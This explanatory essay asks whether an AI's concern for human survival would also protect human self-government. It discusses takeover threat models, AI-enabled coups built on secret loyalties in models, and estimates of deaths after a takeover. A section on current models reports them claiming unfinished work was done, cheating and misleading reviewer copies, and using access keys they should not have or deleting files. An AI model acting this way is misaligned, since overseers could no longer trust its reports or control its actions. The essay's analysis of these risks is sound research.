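# Human survival without human control: what a shared interest in survival protects and what it leaves exposed

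## What a survival floor is and what it leaves open

A population can have food, housing and physical safety and still be unable to change anything about its government. Its members might choose their own meals, friends and hobbies and face no threats, but neither they nor their children can dismiss an official, repeal a rule or redirect a public budget. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises two versions of such a world from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and humans survive in both. In one, an artificial intelligence runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In the other, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals.

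Much of the discussion of advanced AI concerns whether humans would survive it. Many agents have reason to want humans to survive, including employees of AI companies, who would otherwise die with everyone else, and perhaps AI systems that care slightly about people. How much this shared interest protects beyond life itself is a separate question, and answering it requires defining a few terms.

A *survival floor* is a limit on what an agent will do or accept that rules out human extinction but nothing less severe. The agent may be a person, a company, a government or an AI system. Its floor can come from having a *stake* in human survival, which means it would itself be worse off if humans went extinct, or from *valuing* human survival for its own sake.

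*Human agency* is people's effective power to make choices that shape their own lives and their society, including the power to change course later. The word "effective" excludes a ballot that alters nothing. The power to change course excludes a people who once voted freely to hand over their affairs and can no longer take them back. (How to measure any of this is a harder problem than defining it.)

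*Disempowerment* is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, whether or not anyone dies. It is *permanent* when there is no realistic way to recover. It is *relative* when people stay well off but lose their share of influence, and *absolute* when they can no longer secure basic needs. AI could cause disempowerment in several ways. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) mentions a group of humans using AI to seize power from everyone else, and AI making the world so complex that people struggle to understand or steer it. *Gradual disempowerment* happens through many separate handovers of work and decisions to AI, with no seizure of power at any point.

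Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses *AI takeover* for cases in which AI systems seize effectively all power, where those systems go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other human group controls them. This definition excludes power that AI systems buy from humans in deals the systems largely keep. Other writers use the term more loosely. Christiano (2023), for example, uses it in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* as shorthand for total human disempowerment by any route.

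A *mildly misaligned* system has goals or habits that depart somewhat from what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, but it has no aim of seizing power or killing. One example is an adviser that flatters its clients a little. Such a system could respect a survival floor perfectly and still give bad advice about who should run the electricity grid.

### The floor as a constraint

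The simplest way to make a survival floor precise is as a constraint on a choice. Let *V*(*a*) be the value that an agent places on option *a*, and *p*(*a*) the probability of human extinction if it takes that option. The agent then does the following:

Choose *a* to maximise *V*(*a*), subject to *p*(*a*) ≤ *e*.

The number *e* is the highest extinction risk the agent will tolerate. Suppose it is 1%, and the agent has three plans for running a country's infrastructure (the figures are invented). Under the first, an AI system does the work and elected councils can overrule it. The extinction risk is 0.4% and *V* is 100. The second plan removes the councils. The risk is the same, but *V* is 101 because nobody has to wait for a vote. The third plan is to expand as fast as possible, which has a risk of 3% and a *V* of 150.

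The floor rules out the fast expansion. Both remaining plans meet the limit, so the agent chooses between them by *V* alone, and it abolishes the councils for a gain of one unit, as it would for a gain of a thousandth of a unit. To save the councils, *V* itself would have to include a term for agency worth more than the time lost in voting, and that term, rather than the floor, would protect people's say in their affairs. The floor also doesn't make the agent prefer a risk of 0.1% to one of 0.9%. For that, *V* would have to count survival as well.

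Agency can still matter if it affects *p*. If the councils catch dangerous errors, abolishing them may push the risk above 1%, and the agent will keep them for safety. But the councils can also increase the risk, because people with real power sometimes start wars. If the councils raised the extinction risk to 1.2%, the floor would rule out the plan that includes them, however much the agent valued elections.

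All this assumes a strict limit that no gain in *V* can outweigh. An agent might instead give survival a weight *w* and maximise *V*(*a*) − *w* × *p*(*a*). With a weight of 1,000, the fast expansion scores 150 − 30 = 120, against 101 − 4 = 97 for the plan without councils, so the agent accepts the higher risk. With a weight of 2,000, the scores are 90 and 93, so it declines. A small weight therefore protects people only until a plan that endangers them offers a large enough gain in *V*. We do not know which form an AI system's concern for survival would take. Bales mentions that training might restrict the means AI systems use in a way that rules out harming humans, but he does not assess this possibility.

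A reader's comment beneath the Redwood Research notes gives a worked example of survival as a weight. The AI loses 1 unit of value for each living human it kills. It values a star at 1,000 units if it keeps the star for its own use and at 10 if it hands the star to humans. Killing all eight billion people would lose it 8 billion units, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. But it would never hand humans a star, because it would lose 990 units each time. People would stay alive and plausibly happy, with only the resources needed to keep them that way. The commenter thought it only about 1% likely that AI systems would come to care about people through preferences acquired in training, so the example shows how such preferences would work and is not a forecast.

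A survival floor can also mean either that the species survives or that each person now living does, and the difference is large. Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, extinction would be around 25% likely and about half of all living people would die in expectation. Extinction accounts for only half of those expected deaths. The rest come from the other 75% of cases, in which the species survives but about 35% of people die during the takeover or its aftermath. With eight billion people alive, that is nearly three billion deaths in a world that meets the species-level floor. Redwood describes its notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the percentages deserve little trust, but the difference between the two floors doesn't depend on them.

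Even a person's survival is not sharply defined. The same notes count it as death if an AI alters someone without informed consent so drastically that they become an extremely different person, for instance by rewiring them to approve of it. A floor that protected individuals in this sense would also protect a small part of their agency.

### Survival and control as separate questions

Since survival and control can come apart, there are four combinations. Tegmark's scenarios, as Conn lists them, supply an example of each.

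| | Humans survive | Humans die out |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold control** | "Enslaved God": humans confine a superintelligent AI and decide how to use the technology and wealth it produces | "Self-destruction": humans drive themselves extinct, say by nuclear or biological means, before anyone builds a superintelligence |
| **Humans have lost control** | "Benevolent Dictator" and "Zookeeper": an AI runs the world and people live in it, contentedly or not | "Conquerors": an AI takes control and gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources |

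An agent with only a survival floor cares which column it ends up in, but not which row. It is also indifferent between the two worlds in the lower left cell, although most inhabitants welcome their situation in one and lament it in the other.

The upper left cell does not guarantee agency for everyone either. The humans in control may be only the few who hold the confined AI, and Conn notes that the results could be good or bad depending on who they are. Someone living under such a group could be in the same position as the population described at the start.

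### Power over people and power to do things

Bales argues that the assumption that somebody else must lose whatever power AI systems gain conflates two things that philosophers distinguish. On that assumption, one might expect the lower row to fill up by itself as AI systems become powerful.

*Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. This power doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how each player trains and where they play, but with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. Bales calls such power *domination* when it is illegitimate. He suggests that one factor in legitimacy is whether the holder could use the power against people's interests or without having to respond to them. On this account, a ruler can dominate people without ever giving an unwelcome order.

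*Power to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Bales concentrates on the capacity to build a flourishing life, which requires food, shelter, social connections and some source of meaning. He calls the loss of that capacity *incapacitation*, and he calls humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation *disenfranchisement*. The comfortable population from the start of this section has suffered little incapacitation but complete disenfranchisement. It also lives under domination if its rulers could ignore its interests without facing consequences.

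Domination is always over someone else, so one side's gain is always another's loss. The power to do things, however, can grow for everyone at once. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so able to do more, and the patients who recover can do more as well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns this second kind. It uses a broad definition that Bales takes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Money and technology are useful for almost any goal, so systems with goals will tend to acquire them. Humans will not necessarily have less as a result. The simple argument works only if "power" means the ability to do things when AI systems acquire it and domination when humans lose it.

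Humans might still lose power, but this requires further assumptions. An AI system might want to control people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Bales points out that this requires the system's ability to fall within a fairly narrow range. A weak system could not control people, and a very strong one would have little to gain from their work and little to fear from their anger. Force would also have to work better than trade, which it may not, especially if there are several competing AI systems and humans can ally with some of them against the others.

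The other route involves resources and does not require AI systems to control anybody. A new mining technique may increase the supply for everyone, but taking from a limited supply leaves less for others. How much less depends on what Bales, following earlier work, calls the scope of a system's goals. A system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can find a use for everything, including the things people need to live. Bales regards the arguments for expecting such unbounded goals as speculative. He also leaves aside the case of many modest systems that together crowd people out, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to takeover. His analysis shows that the loss of human power is not automatic, but it does not establish that the loss is improbable.

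In Bales's hardest case to classify, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in it. This could happen because the AI systems have a minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy, or because humans hold weapons destructive enough that taking the Earth is not worth the risk. Unlike the population in the opening case, these humans govern themselves, but they have no say in almost all of what civilisation as a whole does. Bales calls them largely disenfranchised but leaves somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how bad the situation is. The table's rows are therefore the ends of a scale, and this case falls between them.

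### Catastrophe without extinction

The standard definitions of the worst outcomes cover more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted in LessWrong's *Existential risk*. His later definition, used in the review *Extinction of the human species*, refers to premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. The word "premature" is there because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe.

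In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorts such catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form that has little or no value. Greaves gives an example of such a dystopia, in which a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most future people live very badly.

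Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's mentions human control. Bostrom's refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord as writing that if people somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. A future that AI systems direct is therefore not by definition an existential catastrophe, even if *Homo sapiens* never regains influence over it. A population with food, housing and safety could still be living through one, depending on whether its situation is permanent and how much of its potential remains.

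## The comparison with human employees

An engineer at a ministry that runs an electricity grid might go home early on Fridays, praise the minister's bad ideas and spend part of each week seeking a job at a private utility. His aims differ somewhat from the ministry's, much as a mildly misaligned AI system's aims differ from its principal's, but the grid keeps running. Large firms and states employ many people like him and still function, because managers know the common faults, check important work and dismiss the worst offenders. Almost no employee wants humanity to end, and this limits the harm they might do without any manager having to enforce it. On this argument, an AI system with the faults of ordinary staff and an equally firm aversion to human extinction would be no more dangerous than the person it replaced.

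Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, makes the argument more general. He starts from Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI could meet that definition because it shares the operator's values, or because it gets something in return. Barnett imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It does its job properly, collects a wage and spends it on paperclips. Most dealings between strangers work the same way, as when a diner gets a meal from a cook without the two needing to share any values.

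In a reply beneath the post, Barnett writes that humans are "largely misaligned with each other", yet the world is mostly at peace, even where some people have far more power than others. Retired people could not physically defend their savings, but nobody regularly takes their money. Barnett credits law and compromise, and he expects both to work among AI systems. The law would deal with a single AI that stole. AIs could still decide together to expropriate humans, but each will be obsolete one day, so none should want a norm that lets the strong rob the obsolete. A very capable AI could also earn high wages, which is safer than attempting a coup that might fail.

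A commenter, Marcel D, replied that this ignores collective action problems. One AI's theft would hardly affect whether the norm survives, so each AI may as well steal before the others do. Barnett answered that expropriation on this scale would have to be a collective decision from the start, as it would be if a country decided to confiscate the wealth of everyone over 90. That answers the objection about individual theft, but AI systems might agree to take property from humans and never from older AIs, in which case the precedent would not threaten them.

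Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned the premise that humans are "largely misaligned" with one another. People care less about a stranger than about themselves, but most don't want strangers to suffer, and "largely misaligned" is too vague to show where they fall between caring equally and wishing harm. He expects future AIs to be less aligned with a random human than random humans are with one another. If he is right, peace among humans is weak evidence about how peaceful a world with AI systems would be.

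Another commenter, titotal, suggested grading alignment instead of treating it as all or nothing. Titotal thought perfect alignment was probably impossible, but that an AI that won't wipe out humanity is "probably not that difficult" to make. In between is an AI that won't kill anyone, and titotal thought trade with such a system would be safe because a power struggle could not end in our destruction. The two lower grades protect the survival of the species and of each person, but an AI could meet either and still win the power struggle.

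### Dying with everyone else

An employee has a stake in preventing human extinction whatever his character or values, because he would die too. An AI system that could keep running without people has no such stake, so any protection has to come from what it values.

A small calculation shows how much work the stake does. Let *G* be what an agent gains from some plan and *r* the extinction risk that the plan adds. Let *L* be what the agent itself would lose if humans died out, and *w* the weight it gives to human survival for its own sake. The agent turns the plan down if

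*G* < *r* × (*L* + *w*).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the plan adds a risk of 1%, and that an employee would lose 1,000 units by dying (*L*) but gives the rest of humanity a weight (*w*) of only 5. He rejects the plan if it offers a gain below 10.05 units. An AI with the same *w* and nothing of its own to lose accepts any gain above 0.05. To be as cautious as the employee, it would have to care about human survival about two hundred times as much as he does. An employer can also count on *L* without knowing anything about the applicant, whereas the developer of an AI system has to instil *w* and then find out whether that worked.

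The contrast is slightly overstated. Present AI systems run on hardware and electricity that people maintain, so a system that wanted to keep running would have a stake in human survival, though that stake would shrink as machines took over the maintenance. The human stake also doesn't restrain an employee who believes the risk is zero, and a gravely ill person who hopes that rapid progress will cure him might knowingly accept a risk that others would not.

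Humans might also give AI systems a stake on purpose. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed teaching AIs to be averse to risk in the way humans are. Rebellions are rare in rich democracies because people there have too much to lose, and a misaligned AI that preferred a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world would accept a deal. Suppose humans offer an AI 100 units for its cooperation, while a revolt has a 5% chance of winning 10,000 units and a 95% chance of winning nothing. An AI that maximises its expected winnings revolts, because the revolt yields 500 units on average. If the AI's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of what it has, the revolt has an expected value of 5 and the payment a value of 10, so it takes the payment.

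But paying an AI gives it a stake in being paid, which is different from a stake in human survival. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented beneath Barnett's post that paying AIs could make things considerably more likely to go well if safeguards give humans some bargaining power. For example, humans might have a good chance of catching an AI that tried to cheat them, or they might use several different AIs, at least one of which would report the others. He added that the AIs might collude, since they could be very similar. A stake of this kind therefore depends on humans keeping some control and cannot replace that control once they have lost it.

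### Having a say as well as a life

The engineer at the ministry is also a citizen. If the minister asks him to draft a plan that abolishes the elected councils overseeing the grid, he and his children stand to lose their say along with everybody else. That gives him a reason to object, however lazy and ambitious he is at work. Human employees have a personal stake in self-government as well as in survival, but an AI system has no vote to lose. As in the earlier example of the three infrastructure plans, concern for survival alone would not lead it to defend the councils for their own sake, so its developers would have to instil a concern for human agency separately.

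The comparison makes human employees look safer than they are when the risk is a seizure of power, though. Anyone who caused human extinction would die too, but people who seize power can benefit from it. In a country with fifty million voters, a conspirator might exchange one fifty-millionth of the vote for one of twenty seats on a ruling council. Each person has a stake in his own agency, and he can sometimes increase it by taking away other people's. So quite a few employees would like to run the country, even though almost none want humanity to end. They have been held back because they need a great many other people to help them.

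A coup needs soldiers to occupy the streets, officials to keep collecting taxes, and somebody to read out the new government's announcements. Most of these people gain little from the plot, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn its targets. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Commanders of elite units would not carry out the assault, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal can also spread, because a soldier who expects his comrades to hold back has less to fear from holding back himself. Many coups have succeeded anyway, but would-be rulers have had to persuade, pay or frighten many people, and have often failed.

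Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for many people to cooperate in a coup. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later join a coup. A few insiders could also keep the best systems for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves. The report argues that such a coup could happen even in established democracies, and that one person might be able to carry it out.

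Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". He added that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, roughly ten separate minds decide almost everything.

The number of minds matters because refusals help most when they are independent. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people to comply, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If the plot instead uses 1,000 copies of one model that all decide alike, that chance is 99%. Both figures are too extreme, because people influence one another, a plot can survive a few refusals, and copies of a model may behave differently when they see different information.

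Having many copies of one model can also protect human agency. If developers trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, and the training worked, every copy would refuse at once, which no army has ever done. Replacing people with AI therefore weakens the limit set by human refusal only if the systems are more obedient than the people they replace. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against using AI for coups and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would restore some of the independence lost when every system runs the same model. A guarantee that the human species survives adds little protection against a coup, which may kill few people or nobody.

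Barnett doubts that any individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he compares AI systems to genetically engineered humans, who might become much cleverer than everyone else but who he expects would still mostly work within existing institutions. He predicts that unaligned AIs will campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade. Even if he is right, his argument covers only AI systems that pursue their own goals. A general with obedient machines does not need them to rebel, and he might control the institutions they work within.

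### A nonprofit with very fast staff

People can lose control of an organisation that belongs to them even if nobody plots to take it over. In 2026 Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he thinks of using AI for safety research much as he thinks of hiring. He wants the most competent staff he can get, but the risks include hiring someone disruptive, or someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. He said these risks are more severe with AI, but that this doesn't change his overall approach.

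A commenter changed some of the numbers in the comparison. In this version, a large and growing nonprofit hires ten thousand copies of the same person, who thinks fifty times faster than everybody else. The founders plan to retire eventually and hand the organisation over to these recruits, and they want it to keep doing what they would have done. The recruits do good work about 98% of the time. In the other 2%, they seem to mislead their managers knowingly, for example by reporting unfinished tasks as finished. They also flatter, and they cheat on assignments more often than the regular staff do. Because the nonprofit has a lot of hiring to do, some of the recruits work in human resources. A bad hiring decision there can multiply, because the people it brings in select others like themselves.

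Sceptics in the thread objected that this story overrates ordinary employees. People also mislead their managers, they said, and are better at not getting caught. Senior staff are often yes-men, and candidates prepare for interviews just as models learn to recognise tests. In Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, many volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. One commenter argued that current models are in some ways easier to work with than people, since they show little sign of chasing promotion or spending money to protect next year's budget.

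The commenter agreed that humans often have these faults, though less than current models do, and thought this supported the original worry. Nonprofits very often end up far from their founding mission, especially when they grow a lot while the world changes around them. The commenter called this the default outcome in such conditions and thought a fiftyfold speed advantage would make it much worse. The sceptic agreed that organisations drift with human staff and would drift with present AI systems too, but denied that this was a massive risk. Preventing the drift might even do harm, because it would concentrate power. The speed advantage also seemed similar to having a hundred times as many employees, as some corporations and governments do.

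On the last point, the commenter seems to have the better case. Drift through hiring happens in sequence, since each generation of staff has to settle in before it chooses the next. Suppose that ten rounds of hiring, at two years each, turn the nonprofit into something its founders would not recognise. A larger staff wouldn't shorten those twenty years, but staff who work fifty times faster could get through the ten rounds in about five months, and a board that meets quarterly would have one or two chances to object. This assumes that no step has to wait for a human. The founders could therefore slow the drift by insisting on approving each round, but they would give up much of the speed for which they hired the recruits.

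The rest of the disagreement is largely about what counts as a disaster. The sceptical side took the commenter's claim to be about "AI notkilleveryoneism", slang for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. By that standard, a nonprofit drifting from its purpose is a small matter. But its founders lose agency, and the loss is lasting if they have already retired and cannot take the organisation back. Donors can still move their money to another nonprofit, though this helps only if the same recruits don't staff that one too.

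### Everyday faults in current models

The 2% in the nonprofit story is a rough impression. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) gives a fuller account, based mostly on one researcher's experience with two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left out the harder parts and then claimed to have finished, often with a long list of what it had done. In a small research project that involved reproducing a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When the researcher asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Opus 4.6 was better but had the same fault.

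On very difficult, long, unsupervised tasks, the models cheated quite often, and their reports did not make this clear. Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped, but the reports sometimes convinced the reviewer that failed work had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when the researcher had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. The researcher writes that a human colleague who behaved like this would seem "pathologically dishonest", but warns that traits that go together in people need not go together in AI systems.

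Redwood Research guesses that the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to check, where work that only looks successful can earn the same reward as work that succeeds. It does not suspect hidden goals or deliberate sabotage. If its guess is right, the models resemble the engineer who tells the minister what he wants to hear.

These are one user's impressions, and the Redwood researcher says he pushes the models close to their limits, on tasks where such faults are more common and more visible. Some opinion inside Anthropic is more favourable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for the company's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", despite some issues. The two assessments may partly reflect different uses, since a model can be reliable on routine programming and untrustworthy on open-ended research. The researcher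 gives about a 70% chance that the specific behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will have virtually disappeared.

However, he thinks similar faults will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can test the answer. Much of politics consists of such tasks. A ministry soon notices if the software that balances its grid fails, but the ministry and the voters who rely on its AI adviser's report on whether to abolish the councils may never find out that the adviser skipped the hard part. People need accurate advice to use whatever power they have, so a fault that kills nobody can still reduce their agency. The faults may also become more serious. Redwood Research argues, with many caveats, that a system which learned to pursue apparent success over longer periods and by broader means could eventually have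 reason to take over.

The researcher also saw a few cases of what Anthropic calls "overeagerness", in which a model trying to finish a job uses access keys it shouldn't, deletes files or crosses a security boundary. He notes that others have reported more cases. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents acted outside their authority without threatening anyone's survival, so a survival floor would not have forbidden what they did.

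## The case that a slight concern for human survival would keep people alive

Suppose that later AI systems, with much worse faults than current models have, seized effectively all power. Some people who take this possibility seriously still doubt that everyone would die, including Ryan Greenblatt, Alignment Research Center founder Paul Christiano, and LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov. All three argue that such powerful systems could keep people alive using almost none of their resources, so even a slight concern for people might be enough.

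Greenblatt expects that everyone would die if AI systems had no concern for human survival and nobody gave them another reason to spare people. The deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial expansion. AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials.

### What it would cost to spare people

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would mainly delay the AI. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume. He guesses that the delay would last less than a month, and thinks it would very likely last less than a year. The AI would lose some resources by waiting, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. But that process takes billions of years,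 and a month is only one twelve-billionth of a billion years. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use.

Keeping humans alive would take a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a takeover to kill everyone, give the figures in "To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person needs about 100 watts to live, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out nearly 400 trillion trillion watts, about 500 trillion times as much. They accept that the amount needed is tiny but answer that an AI would still have to care enough about human survival to use the energy that way.

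Greenblatt distinguishes three things an AI might preserve. The cheapest is a set of *uploads*, digital copies of people's brains that run on computers.

| What the AI preserves | Main source of delay | Greenblatt's guess at the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | Moving more of the expansion into space | Probably under a year, and under a billionth of resources |
| Living people, in shelters if necessary | Building the shelters and moving people in | Probably under a month, and less than preserving the Earth |
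| Uploads only | Scanning everyone before they die | Perhaps a trillionth of resources, or less |

An AI with a very weak concern for people might therefore destroy the biosphere and keep humanity indoors. It might also scan everyone and discard the bodies. But in the comments beneath his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says that scanning people and sheltering them seem to involve comparable delays. If so, few AI systems would accept the delay needed to upload people but not the delay needed to keep them physically alive.

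### A small share can be a large amount

Nesov says a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies. A billionth of that is four galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought this undermined the argument. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might choose a galaxy over the Earth every time.

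Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent is willing to spend some small share of whatever it has. The two kinds lead to different decisions. Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humanity, and *R* the total it could reach. An AI with a proportional concern spares people if

*c* < *s*,

where *s* is the share it is willing to spend. An AI with a fixed concern spares them if

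*c* × *R* < *k*,

where *k* is the most it would give up for them. Because *R* is enormous, a fixed concern can fail even when *c* is minute.

The AI in the earlier example has a fixed concern for human survival, and would give up at most 8 million stars to avoid killing everyone. A billionth of the stars in four billion galaxies is about 400 billion stars, if the galaxies resemble ours, so the AI would let humanity die rather than give up that share. It would spare people only if doing so required no more than about one 50-trillionth of the stars.

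Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep humans. But he thinks proportional concern is fairly natural, because people show something like it. Even someone who usually judges actions by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thinks this is a human habit and a poor guide to systems that developers train by reward. Neither has evidence about systems powerful enough to face the choice, but the argument works only if "slight concern" means something fairly specific.

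### Where the concern might come from

Christiano's main evidence is how people treat creatures that have no power over them. People kill cows, but they do it because they gain something. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on helping weak creatures get what they want. He puts a trillionth of those resources at about $100 a year, and most societies would pay more than that to protect the environment or to honour gods that many of their members doubt exist. Humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, and they have this concern, so Christiano finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will have a million times less of it.

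Human kindness is a single example, so it is weak evidence about AI systems, and people may have singled out a trait that is peculiar to them. Humans also enjoy art, but that doesn't show that AI systems will. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it. Humans would ask this even if they weren't kind themselves, so their kindness is better evidence about AI than their enjoyment of art is.

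He also thinks that a mind with many loosely related preferences is likely to have at least one that favours people. Suppose an AI has 200 separate concerns, each with a 1% chance of including some regard for weaker creatures (the figures are invented). The chance that at least one includes it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, if the concerns arise independently, but only 1% if they all come from a single source. Training would do little to remove such a concern, because a preference that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources hardly affects its performance. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave kindly towards users.

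Christiano takes seriously one counterargument, that further training could remove whatever kindness AI systems began with. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. He thinks training would remove kindness only if kindness put a system at a disadvantage in training, which it might if developers trained the system for long enough on tasks where kindness hurt its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares object in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) that most slightly human-like preferences would be distorted and would not give people a good future.

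The other possible source of concern is trade. An AI might later meet aliens who cared about humans and would reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate predict one another's behaviour and act as if they had made a bargain. For instance, a distant civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might use some of its resources to further the goals of AI systems that spare their makers. An AI that predicted this could gain by sparing humans.

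In a comment, Greenblatt guessed that there was about a 35% chance that AI systems would intrinsically care enough about human survival to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He guessed that there was about a 75% chance that trade would give them reason to use that much, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one holding would be about 84% (1 − 0.65 × 0.25). But Greenblatt agrees that they are correlated, and his conditions on trade lower the figure further. Elsewhere in the thread he put the chance of intrinsic concern at roughly 50%, so he evidently doesn't hold these numbers firmly.

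The commenter who devised the example of the AI and the stars agreed with much of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10–15% at most. The commenter thought trade with aliens was the most likely reason, at 5–10%, but doubted it because the aliens would have to care about losing humans in particular. Most kind aliens might be just as satisfied with a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

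### When a slight concern isn't enough

Greenblatt describes three circumstances in which an AI with a small motive to keep people alive could still let its expansion kill them. One is impatience. He thinks a tiny motive may fail if a month's delay would make the AI lose more than about one part in a million of what it values. That would happen if the AI valued each year just over 0.001% less than the year before. At 1% a year, it would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, which is more than 800,000 times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate.

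Governments often use discount rates of several per cent to appraise public projects, so an AI with a much lower rate could still be too impatient to spare anyone. However, an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power for the sake of distant galaxies. Greenblatt expects such systems to be more willing to make deals with humans, which would make a takeover less likely.

Another danger is a race between AI systems that can't coordinate. As a group, they would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but a system that stops for a month while its rivals keep building may lose most of its share to them. Christiano regards conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Each system might prefer that people live and still be unwilling to be the one that slows down.

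An AI with a slight concern for human survival might also never act on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing small goals that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work, because someone has to notice each goal, plan for it and see it through. Greenblatt thinks AI systems in charge of a huge industrial expansion might manage this better than people do, so he considers such neglect possible but unlikely.

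A slight concern gives much less protection against deaths from other causes. If killing people improved an AI's chances of winning a struggle for power, a willingness to devote a billionth of its resources to keeping them alive wouldn't restrain it. Nor would that willingness outweigh a wish to kill people or remake them. Greenblatt thinks only a large concern, such as one that made human welfare one of the AI's main priorities, could greatly reduce deaths in those cases.

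### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AI systems that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He estimates about a 20% chance that one of the circumstances above would make that motive insufficient. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, so he concludes that the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is roughly 70%.

He then makes two adjustments. First, there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI systems would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This lowers the 20% to about 15%. Second, the systems might not want to expand quickly. After both adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The chance that everyone dies equals the chance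 he gives to the systems having no motive to keep people alive. He doesn't derive it that way, but it fits his view that nobody would survive without such a motive.

On these figures, expansion kills around 30% of people in expectation. Half of that comes from extinction, about 7 percentage points from cases in which a high fraction die but some survive, and another 7 or so from cases in which a smaller fraction die.

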